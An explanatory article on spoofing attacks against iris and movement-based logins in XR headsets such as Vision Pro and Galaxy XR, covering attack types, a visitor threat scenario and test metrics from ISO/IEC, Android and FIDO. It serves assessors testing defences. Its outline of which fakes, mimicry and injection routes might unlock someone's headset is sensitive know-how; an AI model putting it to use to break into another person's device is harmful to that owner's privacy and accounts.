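# Spoofing attacks on biometric login in virtual and augmented reality headsets, and how to test defences against them

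## How a headset recognises its wearer

Biometric login uses a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a fingerprint, an iris or a way of walking, to check that the person at a device is its registered user. It suits XR headsets (head-worn devices for virtual, augmented or mixed reality, including smart glasses with a display) because typing a password on a floating keyboard is slow, and the headset already has cameras and motion sensors that track its wearer. Several makers sell headsets that unlock by scanning the iris. Researchers have built experimental logins that use the face, eye movements, gait, or head and hand movements.

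A biometric login can let in the wrong person by accident, when a stranger resembles the user closely enough. Someone can also deceive it deliberately with a photograph, an artificial eye, a recording or an imitation, which is called spoofing. A system may be excellent at rejecting strangers who make no attempt to deceive it and still be easy to spoof, because of what its sensors record and how its software uses that recording to decide whether to accept the wearer.

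### What the sensors record

Samsung's Galaxy XR, which went on sale in October 2025, is a fair example of the sensors in a headset. Samsung's *Introducing Galaxy XR* (2025) lists four eye-tracking cameras, six world-facing tracking cameras, two high-resolution cameras that show the wearer the surrounding room, five inertial measurement units (motion sensors), a depth sensor and six microphones.

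The inward cameras photograph the eyes in near-infrared light, which is just beyond visible red and comes from small LEDs in the headset. Software normally uses these images to track gaze, by finding the pupil and working out where the wearer is looking. The images also show the iris, the textured ring around the pupil. The survey *Security and Privacy in Virtual Reality* (Giaretta, 2022) treats this as a privacy problem and describes an experiment in which a blurring filter made iris patterns unrecognisable but gaze detection still worked. Gaze tracking therefore needs less detail than iris recognition, so a headset with eye tracking does not necessarily take pictures good enough for an iris login.

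Near-infrared light also reveals the distinctive structure of an iris whatever the colour of the eye, according to Apple's *Optic ID matching security*. In visible light, pigment hides much of the texture of a dark iris.

Headset cameras have a less favourable view of the iris than a wall-mounted scanner, which faces the eye directly. The headset's display sits in front of the eye, so the cameras usually view the eye at an oblique angle, from below or from the side. A circle seen from 40 degrees off its axis appears narrowed in one direction to about 77% of its true width (the cosine of 40 degrees), and the software has to correct for this before comparing iris images. Lids and lashes cover part of the iris, the LEDs leave bright reflections on the eye, and the angle changes whenever the headset slips on the nose. Magic Leap, which makes augmented reality headsets for businesses, advises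 checking the fit when an iris scan fails. The cameras also capture some of the periocular region, meaning the eye together with the skin, lids and lashes around it.

Outward-facing cameras record the room, the wearer's hands and sometimes the lower body, but not the face, most of which the headset covers.

An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure changes in speed and rotation many times a second. Walking produces a repeating pattern in these measurements, which gait recognition uses. Combined with data from the tracking cameras, the measurements also give the headset's position and orientation in the room. Tracked controllers supply the same information for each hand, plus button presses.

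In a 2020 experiment that Giaretta describes, Miller and colleagues showed 511 people five short 360-degree videos each and asked them only to watch. A standard classifier identified the right person from the motion data in well over four out of five cases. Height, posture and the resting place of the hand controllers were among the most useful measurements. A motion system therefore partly recognises body size, which a stranger of similar build shares. The experiment tested identification, which means picking one person out of a known group. A login does verification, which means comparing a sample with the data of one claimed user and accepting or rejecting it. Papers on headsets report both, but high identification accuracy does not show how often an outsider would get in.

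### One login, step by step

This section's main example is Optic ID, the iris login on Apple's Vision Pro headset. It also covers Magic Leap 2 and Microsoft's HoloLens 2 where their makers explain a step more fully.

To enrol, the user first sets a passcode and then gives the system samples of the trait. On Magic Leap 2, the user follows a series of targets with their eyes while keeping their head still, then focuses on shrinking dots. The Vision Pro's cameras photograph the eyes under near-infrared light that varies across space and time. From these images, the software computes and stores a template, a numerical description of the user's trait that it compares with every later sample.

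At each login the cameras capture a fresh sample. The Vision Pro displays the Optic ID icon in the centre of the wearer's line of sight, and Apple's *Biometric security* lists confirming the user's attention by gaze tracking among the design aims. Purchases have a stricter condition, described in Apple's *About Optic ID advanced technology*: an Apple Pay authorisation succeeds only if the user is looking directly at the app making the sale and the payment sheet is visible. A gaze check can show that an eye points at the right spot without establishing whose eye it is or whether it is alive.

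The next step is feature extraction, in which the software isolates the iris and reduces it to numbers. These numbers must stay fairly stable even though every image of the same eye is different, because the pupil widens and narrows, the lids move and the headset sits a little differently each time. Magic Leap describes its template as a filtered image of the iris built on strings of binary data. Apple refers only to a "mathematical representation". The company used more than a billion images to develop the neural networks and algorithms that produce and compare these representations.

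Apple carries out this work in the Secure Enclave, a processor isolated from the one that runs apps, and in a protected part of the chip's neural-network hardware. The templates stay there, encrypted. The headset deletes the eye images as soon as the calculation is done, and apps receive only the result, success or failure. Magic Leap processes the images on the headset and keeps the encrypted template in a restricted area of the separate computing pack. This isolation makes it harder for malicious software to read a template or forge a match. It doesn't protect against a false eye held in front of the camera, because the secure processor works on whatever image the camera delivers.

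The software compares the new sample with the template and computes a score. For binary templates, it commonly divides the number of positions where the two strings differ by the number of positions compared. If two 2,000-bit strings differ in 500 places, their distance is 0.25. Bits from unrelated eyes agree about half the time, so the distance between them is near 0.5, while two samples of the same eye should have a distance well below that. Other systems compute a similarity score, which is higher when the samples are more alike. In both cases, the software compares the score with a fixed threshold to accept or reject the sample.

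Headsets differ in what they unlock after accepting a wearer. On HoloLens 2, according to Microsoft's *Limiting password use*, a successful iris or PIN sign-in gives access to a private cryptographic key protected by a security chip. The headset uses this key to sign a request to a server, which then grants access to the user's mail and other account data. According to Magic Leap's *Iris Unlock*, apps can encrypt data with a key that depends on the iris check. Besides opening the home screen, a wrong acceptance can therefore expose account data on HoloLens 2 and encrypted app data on Magic Leap.

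Apple states in one document that Optic ID updates its template after each successful authentication. In another, it says more narrowly that the system keeps new representations from some unlock attempts if they would help later matching, for instance because the pupil was a different size. These updates reduce rejections as lighting varies, but a wrongly accepted sample might enter the template, so anyone assessing an adaptive login should ask which samples qualify for an update. After login, the cameras also keep checking that the eye area remains in view, and Optic ID relies on this unbroken tracking if an app asks for authentication again. Apple's wording suggests that a later approval in the same session may depend on the headset having stayed on the same head, with no new iris comparison.

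### Where to set the threshold

The choice of threshold decides which mistakes a login makes. Suppose a system gives similarity scores from 0 to 100, and suppose its builders have collected twenty of them (the numbers are invented). Ten come from the real user:

58, 66, 71, 74, 78, 81, 84, 88, 91, 95

The other ten come from strangers who put the headset on and presented their own eyes:

12, 19, 25, 31, 36, 42, 49, 55, 62, 69

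The groups overlap. The user's worst sample, perhaps taken with the headset askew, scored 58, and two strangers did better than that. No threshold sorts all twenty correctly. If the system accepts every score at or above the threshold, the results are these:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | False match rate | User's samples rejected | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
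| 60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 80 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The false match rate is how often the system accepts another person's ordinary sample as the user's, and the false non-match rate is how often it rejects the real user. Many papers call these the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR). Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. In this example, both rates are 10% at a threshold of 65, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarises a system in one number, but a product can use a different threshold. A headset that guards company accounts might use 70 and reject its real user more often, while one that only picks the right player profile in a living room could use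 60. Improving both rates together requires a better matcher, which separates the two groups of scores more widely.

Real tests need far more than twenty scores. A test with ten strangers can reveal a false match rate of 10%, but even if none of them is falsely matched, the true rate could still be several per cent.

Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the probability of a false match, in which "a random person in the population" could unlock a user's Vision Pro, at less than 1 in 1,000,000. For the fingerprint login Touch ID, it gives less than 1 in 50,000 with a single finger enrolled. Apple says the probability with Optic ID is higher if the user enrols only one eye, an option it offers for accessibility. It publishes no false non-match rate beside these figures, so readers cannot tell how often the strict threshold rejects the legitimate user.

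The figure covers random strangers, not fakes. A stranger's own iris produces a score from the lower of the two groups above, but a good copy of the user's iris carries the user's own pattern, so its score may fall in the upper group. In the invented example, a copy that scored 72 would pass at a threshold of 70, where the false match rate was zero. Raising the threshold to 75 would stop it but would also turn away the real user four times in ten. Because of this trade-off, products add a separate check on whether the sample is genuine. In Optic ID, another neural network analyses the authenticity of the iris and the region around it, and Apple says that it defends against photos and masks. Apple gives no error rate for that network, so the chance that a good fake would get through is unknown and could be tiny or far above one in a million.

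### Which products use which login

At the end of 2026, most headset logins rely on the iris or a passcode. Apple, Samsung, Magic Leap and Microsoft each document an iris login. For its Quest headsets, Meta documents only a passcode or unlocking from the phone app. For the Ray-Ban Display, its smart glasses with a screen in the lens, it describes a passcode or unlocking by phone.

| Device | Login in the maker's documents | Scope and conditions |
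|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | Iris or passcode | Unlocks the headset, approves purchases, signs in to apps (Apple) |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Iris | Unlocks the headset and enters passwords in certain apps (Samsung) |
| Magic Leap 2 | Iris, PIN or password | Iris works when the device wakes from sleep, not after a cold start (Magic Leap) |
| Microsoft HoloLens 2 | Iris or PIN, among others | Iris is optional; setup requires a PIN (Microsoft) |
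| Meta Quest | Passcode of 4 to 16 digits | Can also protect saved passwords and single apps (Meta) |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Six-digit passcode, or unlocking the phone | Applies each time the wearer puts the glasses on or wakes the display (Meta) |

Where the maker describes the setup, every iris login in the table has a passcode or PIN as a fallback, so the iris is rarely the only way to log in.

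Some Ray-Ban Display users may have received a palm login, but Meta's own documents do not confirm it. In June 2026 Android Central's *Update alert* reported a feature named Palm Unlock, based on screenshots that one user had posted on Reddit. According to the screenshots, palm data would stay on the glasses. The reporter could only guess that wearers would hold an open hand in front of the glasses. Other owners, at least one of them on the same software version, could not find the feature. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) do not list it in the entries up to 29 June, and Meta's online device-lock instructions did not mention it in August.

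A headset with eye cameras does not necessarily offer iris login. HTC's Vive Focus Vision can track the eyes, but VIVE's *Setting a device passcode* describes its device lock as a code of four to eight digits. Meta presented no new Quest at its September 2026 event. *Meta VR Glasses hands-on* (Bell, 2026) instead describes trying a lighter pair of glasses with hand and eye tracking, which does not guarantee iris login either. The glasses go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,300, according to *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing* (Takahashi, 2026).

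None of these makers documents a login that recognises people by their gait, their eye movements or the motion of their head and hands. Optic ID identifies the wearer by the iris and uses gaze to confirm attention. Logins based on movement remain research prototypes, even though headsets already on sale have the sensors they need. The published error rates for these logins therefore describe software that researchers built for their own experiments. The public evidence on the iris logins that people can buy consists largely of what the makers choose to state.

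## Deciding which attackers to test against

Apple's one-in-a-million figure for Optic ID applies to strangers who present their own eyes. Testing a login against deliberate deception requires a longer list of attackers and agreed names for what they do. Most of these names come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the part of the system that captures the sample, made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A presentation made without that goal is called bona fide.

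The definition depends on intent, but ISO/IEC notes that presentation attack detection (PAD), the automatic sorting of attacks from bona fide presentations, cannot infer intent. A system may also be unable to tell an attack from a poor sample given in good faith, such as one from a user whose headset is crooked. This matters little in a laboratory, where testers assign the roles and so know who is attacking.

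The standard divides attackers into impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, and concealers, who want it not to recognise them. According to the 2018 survey *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, an impostor who targets a particular person must get hold of an image of that person's iris, the stored template or something equivalent, while a concealer only has to hide their own iris texture. A patterned contact lens almost always does this. Concealment is useful to someone on a watch list at a border, but a headset stays locked for anyone it fails to recognise, so a login test needs only impostors.

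The standard's first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), distinguishes impostors who want to be recognised as a specific person from those who want to be recognised as any enrolled user. These goals are the same on a headset with one user, but the second is easier to achieve on a shared headset that compares each sample with every stored template. If the false match rate is 1% per template and the comparisons are independent, a stranger has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, chance of matching at least one of four templates.

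### The types of attack

The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks covers only attacks on a sensor that is working properly. It excludes attacks that modify or replace the sensor or interfere with its connection to the rest of the system. This boundary reflects the access an attacker needs. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) explains that a presentation attack requires no access to the system's inner modules, whereas an injection attack does, because it puts false data into the system after the sensor. A European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, and a proposed ISO/IEC international standard with the same title cover injection attacks and leave presentation attacks to the older standard. Passing one kind of test is therefore not evidence that a product would pass the other.

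*Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) adds the stored template as a third target. Stealing a template doesn't by itself unlock a headset, but the attacker can use the template in another attack.

Headset researchers have tested or considered several types of attacker. In *When (Inter)actions Speak Louder Than (Pass)words*, Jeon, Lim and Kim (2025) built a login that recognises people by how they grab, point and type in virtual reality. They measured its ordinary errors with 24 participants and also had people try to pass as the user. In *HT-Auth*, He, Ran and colleagues (2025) present a login that uses the slight tremor of a tensed neck. Their list of attackers includes someone who films the tremor, computes matching motion-sensor data from the video and feeds that data into the system, bypassing the sensors.

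Kotwal, Ozbulak and Marcel (2024) used a Meta Quest Pro to collect VRBiom, a dataset that covers attacks using objects placed in front of the eye cameras. It holds ten-second videos, of which 900 are genuine recordings of the eye region and 1,104 are attacks made with six types of instrument. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm*, a survey by Cayir, Acar and colleagues (2024), describes a 2022 experiment by R. Miller and colleagues (not the Miller team that identified 511 people by their movements) on a login that recognises how someone throws a virtual ball. The experiment took the two-dimensional path of a throw from ordinary video and matched it with the three-dimensional path the user had enrolled. Outside XR, *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a touch login for phones against several attacks, including the puppet attack, in which the attacker uses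 the real user's body without consent.

| Type | Where it enters | What the attacker must have | Headset study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stranger | At the sensor, with the stranger's own trait | The headset | Jeon and colleagues, in their ordinary error rates |
| Mimicry attack | At the sensor, with the attacker's own body | The headset and some knowledge of how the user moves | Jeon and colleagues |
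| Attack instrument, such as a print or artificial eye | In front of the sensor | The headset, data on the user's trait and an object made from the data | Kotwal and colleagues, as a dataset |
| Replay attack | At the sensor or after it | A recording of the user's own signal and a way to play or insert it | Nearest case found: R. Miller and colleagues, in the survey by Cayir and colleagues |
| Injection attack | After the sensor | Control of the device's software or of the connection to the sensor | He and colleagues, in their list of attackers |
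| Adversarial example | At the sensor or after it | Knowledge of the classifier or many chances to query it, and a way to deliver the altered input | None found in these studies and surveys |
| Puppet attack | At the sensor, with the user's own body | Physical access to both the user and the headset | None found; Ling and colleagues tested phones |

These types can overlap. An adversarial example is an input altered in a calculated way to make a classifier give the wrong answer. It can be a pattern on a physical object, which reaches the system through the camera, or the same pattern in a data file, which has to be injected. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, list adversarial attacks separately from spoofing, which is reasonable because the weakness lies in the classifier. But the route matters just as much for a test plan, because it determines whether a visitor with no control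 of the software could attempt the attack.

### Borderline cases

The published name of an attack can be misleading. Jeon and colleagues call their best-informed attack "video-replay", but the attacker secretly films the user's login from several angles, replays the footage as often as they like to study it, then puts on the headset and copies the movements. This is a mimicry attack, because the headset receives fresh movements from the wrong person's body. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how the login would handle a true replay of the user's recorded sensor data.

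Their "no-knowledge" attacker falls between a stranger and a mimic. This attacker has never seen the user log in, but knows who the user is and roughly how tall they are, and guesses the rest. The "blind" attacker of He and colleagues knows less, and puts on the headset and turns their head at random. Both are close to ordinary strangers, although someone trying to get in may behave differently from a participant just doing the task. Error rates computed from other participants' normal sessions do not capture any such difference.

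Some researchers who study eye movements alter recorded eye images in software and call the result a presentation attack, although they present nothing to a sensor. In a real login, the altered image would have to enter after the camera, so it is an injection attack. Such an experiment can test whether a defence detects the alteration, but not whether the same pattern on a physical object would survive the headset's optics and lighting.

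Testers need to note how each replay attack reaches the system. ISO/IEC lists replay as a method of presentation attack, and Busch treats stopping replays at the capture device as a task for PAD. Both mean a recording played to the sensor, such as a video of a face on a screen. Motion sensors have no obvious equivalent, because an accelerometer responds to physical movement. To replay an exact recording, an attacker would need a machine to move the headset or a way to insert the data after the sensor. The signal He and colleagues consider is injected but is not a replay, because the attacker computes it from video and never had the user's own sensor data. Similarly, R. Miller and colleagues showed that video captures enough of the movement to match the enrolled throw, but an attacker would still need a way to deliver the result to a headset.

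Make-up also falls between types. Busch points out that liveness detection, a check for a living person at the sensor, is not enough against an impostor made up to look like someone else, since the impostor is alive. The attack is also hard to flag because genuine users wear make-up. Headsets that recognise the periocular region, the area around the eye, would have to deal with both problems. ISO/IEC covers such cases by counting bodily characteristics, as well as objects, as possible attack instruments. Most papers on headsets use that term only for objects.

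### When the body is the right one

The puppet attack comes from fingerprint research. *Two-Factor Authentication Approach Based on Behavior Patterns for Defeating Puppet Attacks* (2023) describes an attacker who forces the legitimate user's finger onto the reader. Ling and colleagues also count attacks on victims who are asleep or unconscious. Liveness detection does not stop this attack, because the finger is alive and belongs to the right person.

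Using a sleeping victim to log in does not fit the ISO/IEC standard well. The standard defines an impostor as a person who gives a sample in order to pass as someone else, but a sleeping victim intends nothing and the system recognises them correctly. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) discusses two related attacks: coercion, where a threatened user logs in for the attacker, and conspiracy, where a bribed user does. Both get past the system because the biometric data is genuine.

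A login that measures behaviour may catch a puppet attack, because the user's body is not moving as it normally does. Ling and colleagues combined the pattern of contact on a phone's touchscreen with the phone's motion during the touch. In their study of 38 people, the false acceptance rate stayed below 0.90% for mimicry, replica fingers and puppet attacks. This is encouraging for movement logins on headsets, but the result comes from phones. It also gives little reassurance about coercion, because a frightened user who is awake makes their own movements, perhaps slightly changed by stress.

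A sleeping user is harder to exploit with an iris login than with a fingerprint phone, because their eyes are shut and Optic ID also checks their gaze for attention. An awake user under threat can still provide open eyes and an attentive gaze. No PAD error rate covers that case, and the remedy is probably something other than PAD, such as limiting what a single login can authorise.

In a milder version, the user wears the headset willingly and software deceives them. Cayir and colleagues describe researchers who displayed a fake gaze or controller cursor to make people select objects they had not meant to. The experiment concerned fraudulent advertising and involved no login. An approval that depends partly on where the user looks would still deserve a similar test, because the check could identify the user correctly even if they misunderstood what they were approving.

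### How XR security surveys sort these attacks

Surveys of XR security are of limited help in drawing up a list of attackers to test against, mainly because the literature in them is sorted for other purposes.

Cayir and colleagues sort attacks by the role of the device, distinguishing attacks on XR devices, attacks carried out with them and attacks inside virtual environments. Their survey covers 41 of the 319 papers they found in a February 2023 search. Its section on attacks against behavioural login is based only on R. Miller and colleagues' ball-throwing experiment. "Mimicry attacks" are listed separately, under attacks carried out with XR devices. The example there is an attack on a smartphone, in which an augmented reality display helped attackers copy the way the phone's owner touched the screen, and 87% of the attacks got past the login. A reader could easily mistake that for the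 success rate of mimicry against a headset. The survey mentions that HoloLens offers an iris login but has no heading for fake irises. Kotwal and colleagues, whose VRBiom dataset came later, explain that the lack of a suitable dataset had limited research into such attacks on headsets.

Giaretta's survey includes body movement as a login method and repeats four conditions for using it: the movement must be universal, distinctive, repeatable and collectible. None of these conditions covers whether another person could learn the movement. Repeatability may even weaken security, since a movement that the user makes the same way each time is easier for an observer to copy.

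Rahartomo, Merino and Ghafari (2025), in *Metaverse Security and Privacy Research*, reviewed 114 papers from 2013 to 2024 and classified them by the property at stake. Authentication was the most common security property, with 22 of 68 papers. This category can include both new login methods and attacks on existing ones, so the count doesn't show which attacks researchers have tested. Among the reviewed studies that involved people, the median number of participants was 25. In a typical login experiment, a group of that size has to supply the users, the strangers and the attackers.

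Two recent works come closer to the attacker's point of view. In *Beyond the Headset*, Anjum and Mahmud (2026) reviewed 65 papers relevant to XR in healthcare and assigned each attack to a user, device, network or cloud layer. Under their definitions, a false eye in front of the camera and a false image inserted behind it would both belong to the device layer, although the second demands far more of the attacker. They also record what credentials an attack requires, on a scale that runs from none, through a user's session and administrator rights, to having to bypass biometric protection. This scale treats the difficulty of bypassing a biometric check as fixed, but a spoofing test has to find out how difficult it is.

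Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Protection*, grouped published attacks by the attacker's purpose and then by the part of the system under attack, and showed examples to 23 professional XR developers. The developers were often unaware of risks that their design choices had created. Most XR developers build applications rather than login systems, so the finding doesn't apply directly to login teams. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that the team behind a login system has written down which attackers it considered.

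### What changes when the device sits on someone's head

An attacker has to wear the headset, or get the user to wear it. When the attacker wears it, every sample in a movement login reflects their height and reach as well as their imitation of the user. If all the attackers in a test are much taller or shorter than the users, the login will look safer than it is. Jeon and colleagues' participants ranged in height from about 150 centimetres to over 190, so how attackers are paired with users could matter a good deal in a group like theirs.

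To fool an eye-based login, a fake has to work in the small space between the face and the lenses, under the headset's own lights. This rules out some fakes that might deceive a wall-mounted scanner. But the headset's oblique view may miss signs of a fake that a scanner would catch. A fake that succeeds or fails against a scanner therefore won't necessarily do the same against a headset.

How fully a headset encloses the wearer's eyes affects what an attacker can learn beforehand. Bystanders can see the head and hand movements of someone in a virtual reality headset, but they can't easily see the person's eyes, so eye movements are hard to copy from observation. The wearer may not see who is watching or filming, so the covert recording that Jeon and colleagues assume is more plausible than it would be with someone typing a code on a phone. These differences are smaller with smart glasses,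 which leave the wearer's eyes visible and give the wearer a better view of the room.

Headsets are also usually unlocked at home or at a desk with no one checking, so defence depends entirely on automatic detection. Even an onlooker would see only a person in a headset, because the device hides whatever is in front of the eyes. ISO/IEC observes that the risk of attack at the point of capture has limited the use of biometrics in unsupervised settings. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* reports that many face recognition systems without PAD are fooled by simple tricks that an ordinary person would spot at once.

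### A visitor alone with the headset for ten minutes

Jeon and colleagues describe an attacker who is a visiting friend or relative, left alone with the headset while its owner takes a phone call. This person knows that the headset has a biometric login and wants to access private data, buy something with the stored credit card or install malicious software. If the call lasts ten minutes, the attacker has that long to unlock the headset.

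The visitor can put on the headset and try to log in without imitating the user. If each attempt takes 20 seconds, ten minutes allow 30 attempts. At a false match rate of 1% per attempt, and assuming independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A limit of five attempts would reduce it to about 5%. Attempts by one person are not independent, because someone who resembles the user may get in quickly while someone else may fail every time. The calculation is still a reason to check how many failures the headset allows before it requires a passcode.

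The visitor can also mimic the user if the login recognises movement. How well they do it depends on what they saw or filmed before the call. Jeon and colleagues' "shoulder-surfing" attacker has watched the user log in two or three times and works from memory. The attacker with a video filmed the login on an earlier visit. Mimicry is pointless against an iris login because nobody can change the texture of their own iris.

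A visitor with ten minutes may have time to present an attack instrument, but not to obtain an image of the owner's iris and turn it into something usable, so this visitor must have planned the attack and brought the instrument along. The same applies to a recording meant for the sensor. Test laboratories grade such preparation as attack potential, which Busch defines by the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. His examples include a custom silicone face mask that cost more than $3,000. An assessor can leave expensive instruments out of the tests for a games console in a family home and include them for a headset that gives access to a company's accounts.

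Most visitors who pick up a locked headset cannot carry out an injection attack. They would need control of the software or of the path from the sensor to the matcher, which the lock is meant to prevent. An adversarial example supplied as a data file faces the same barrier. A puppet attack fails because it needs the owner to be present, and the owner is in another room.

If the headset is unlocked, a visitor can read whatever is open without spoofing anything. The login then protects only the actions that require a new check, such as making a purchase or opening saved passwords, and the same attacks apply to those. Some headsets lock again when the owner takes them off, so the assessor should find out how long an unlocked headset stays unlocked. The assessor should also check whether the settings would let a visitor enrol their own eyes or movements without the passcode, since that would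 give them lasting access without having to deceive the sensor.

An attacker with an unlocked headset may also be able to install software, but that doesn't necessarily give them control of the login. Cayir and colleagues describe ransomware that a researcher tested on a Meta Quest 2 as a standard Android app, and spyware that waits for a headset with developer mode switched on. The ransomware was meant to encrypt files and the spyware records the screen, but neither fed false samples to a biometric check. On a Vision Pro, apps receive only the result of the check, so installing one would not bring the attacker much closer to injecting false samples. A research prototype that runs its matcher as an ordinary app may lack this separation, so the assessor has to find out what else on the device could supply data to the matcher.

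To cover this visitor, a movement login needs tests with strangers and with imitators who have studied video, and an iris login needs tests with strangers and with instruments prepared in advance. An attacker may also steal the headset, as He and colleagues allow. A thief has weeks rather than ten minutes and can work on the software undisturbed, so a headset that people carry outside the home also needs tests with injection attacks.

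## Measuring attack success and deciding what passes

Once testers know which attackers to try, they have to decide what counts as a successful attack and how many successes are too many. Some published rates measure only the detector that looks for fakes, while others measure the whole login. A login can be easy to break into even when its detector scores very well.

### The error rates

A PAD system can mistake an attack for a bona fide presentation, or a bona fide presentation for an attack. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it misclassifies, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations it misclassifies. Many papers also give the average of the two, the ACER.

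- APCER = attacks taken for bona fide ÷ all attacks
- BPCER = bona fide presentations taken for attacks ÷ all bona fide presentations
- ACER = (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2

If a detector misses 8 of 200 fakes and raises a false alarm at 6 of 300 genuine samples, its APCER is 4%, its BPCER is 2%, and its ACER, the average of the two, is 3%. ACER treats both errors as equally harmful. But a missed fake is worse on a headset used to log in to company accounts, because it may expose the company's data, while a false alarm only makes the user try again.

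These three rates ignore the matcher, which compares the sample with the template. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) takes it into account. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a guide for makers of Android devices, defines the SAR for a test with E enrolments and U spoof attempts against each. S₁ is the number of successes against the first enrolment, S₂ the number against the second, and so on:

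- SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … for all E enrolments) ÷ (U × E)

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, and NIST, the US standards institute, call this the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). Their definition matches Android's except for a difference in counting, explained below.

When a login requires a sample to pass both PAD and matching, the SAR equals the APCER multiplied by the share of undetected attacks that also match. If the detector misses 10 of 100 fakes and the matcher accepts 8 of those 10, the SAR is 8%.

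A SAR means little without the rate at which the login rejects its real user, because a headset that rejected everyone would have a SAR of zero. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard on PAD testing added a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected genuine users. The combined number can't show which of the two errors is large, so an assessor should still ask for both rates.

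### How a good detector can sit in a weak login

Suppose a tester presents 100 fakes. Ninety are so crude that no matcher would accept them, and ten reproduce the user's iris well enough to fool the matcher. The detector catches all ninety crude fakes and misses all ten good ones. Its APCER is 10%, and with a BPCER of 2% its ACER is 6%. That ACER would look respectable in a paper, even though every fake that could open the headset did.

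An error rate measured per image can also understate how often an attack succeeds. Researchers often test a detector on single images, but a login may take several before it decides. FIDO therefore counts verification transactions, each of which runs from the start of a login to its acceptance or rejection and may include several attempts. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fake images, and a login checks up to ten images and accepts the user as soon as one passes. If the errors were independent, the fake would succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of logins. Errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the 5% alone isn't enough to calculate it.

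Conversely, a mediocre detector may do little harm in a login whose matcher already rejects most fakes. Someone choosing a detector to build into a product needs the APCER and BPCER, while someone judging a finished headset needs the SAR.

### Fakes that could not have matched

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack could have worked without it. If a tester presents a blurred print of the user's iris and the headset stays locked, PAD may have detected the print, or the print may have been too blurred for the matcher to recognise. The tester can't tell which happened if the headset reports only success or failure.

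Android requires a fake to be good enough to pass verification when presentation attack detection (PAD) is absent or switched off. Otherwise, the fake and all tests done with that kind of fake are invalid. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) likewise requires the laboratory to check its fakes before the test and document how it did so. One accepted check is whether the fake can pass as the user on another biometric system without PAD.

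This check is harder to do on a headset than on a phone. An outside tester cannot switch off PAD in a Vision Pro, and a substitute system should capture the eye much as the headset does, from close up and at an angle. For this check, independent testers of a commercial headset probably need the maker's help or a research headset with similar cameras.

The rule doesn't carry over to mimicry attacks, because an imitator's failure to match the user's walk is the result the test is meant to measure. Android has a separate imposter acceptance rate for attempts to mimic a known good sample, and gives voice unlock as an example. But its table of requirements has no numerical limit for that rate, so a tester who measures mimicry against a movement login has no pass mark to apply.

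### Android's three classes

Android sorts biometric logins into three classes. It limits the SAR overall, at each of two attack levels (A and B), and for each kind of attack instrument. FIDO uses the same two labels. Its Level A attacks take a layperson less than a day with standard equipment, and its Level B attacks take up to a week and need some proficiency or specialised equipment.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
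|---|---|---|---|
| Overall SAR | 0–7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Level A instruments | at most 7% | at most 20% | at most 30% |
| Level B instruments | at most 20% | at most 30% | at most 40% |
| Any single kind of instrument | at most 40% (7% recommended) | at most 40% (20% recommended) | at most 40% (30% recommended) |
| False match rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| False non-match rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
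| Longest time before the device asks for a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The class determines what the login may do. A Class 3 login can release an app's encryption keys. A Class 2 login can confirm the user to an app but can't release its keys, and a Class 1 login can only unlock the device. Classes 1 and 2 also fall back to the PIN after four idle hours or three failed attempts. For Classes 2 and 3, the path from sensor to decision must stay secure even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. This requirement defends against injection attacks, which the SAR doesn't measure.

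All three classes permit the same 1 in 50,000 chance of falsely matching a stranger, but they differ in how well they resist deliberate deception. Even in Class 3, the strongest, the permitted SAR of 7% is 3,500 times the permitted false match rate.

The 40% limit for a single kind of instrument is generous. Suppose a test uses fourteen kinds in equal numbers, six at Level A and eight at Level B. One Level B kind succeeds 40% of the time and the other thirteen each succeed 4%. The overall SAR is (40 + 13 × 4) ÷ 14, or about 6.6%. The login meets every mandatory SAR limit for Class 3, but an attacker who knows which kind to use succeeds in two out of five attempts.

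### What FIDO and NIST require

FIDO doesn't allow that kind of averaging. The laboratory tests fourteen kinds of instrument, six at Level A and eight at Level B, and the success rate for each kind must be no higher than 15% for certification at BioLevel 1 and 1+, or 7% at BioLevel 2 and 2+. The laboratory enrols 15 people, makes one instrument of each kind for each person and carries out ten transactions with it. That gives 150 transactions per kind, of which at most 22 may succeed under the 15% limit and at most 10 under the 7% limit. The instrument in the example above, with its 40% success rate, would succeed about 60 times, which is over the limit at every level.

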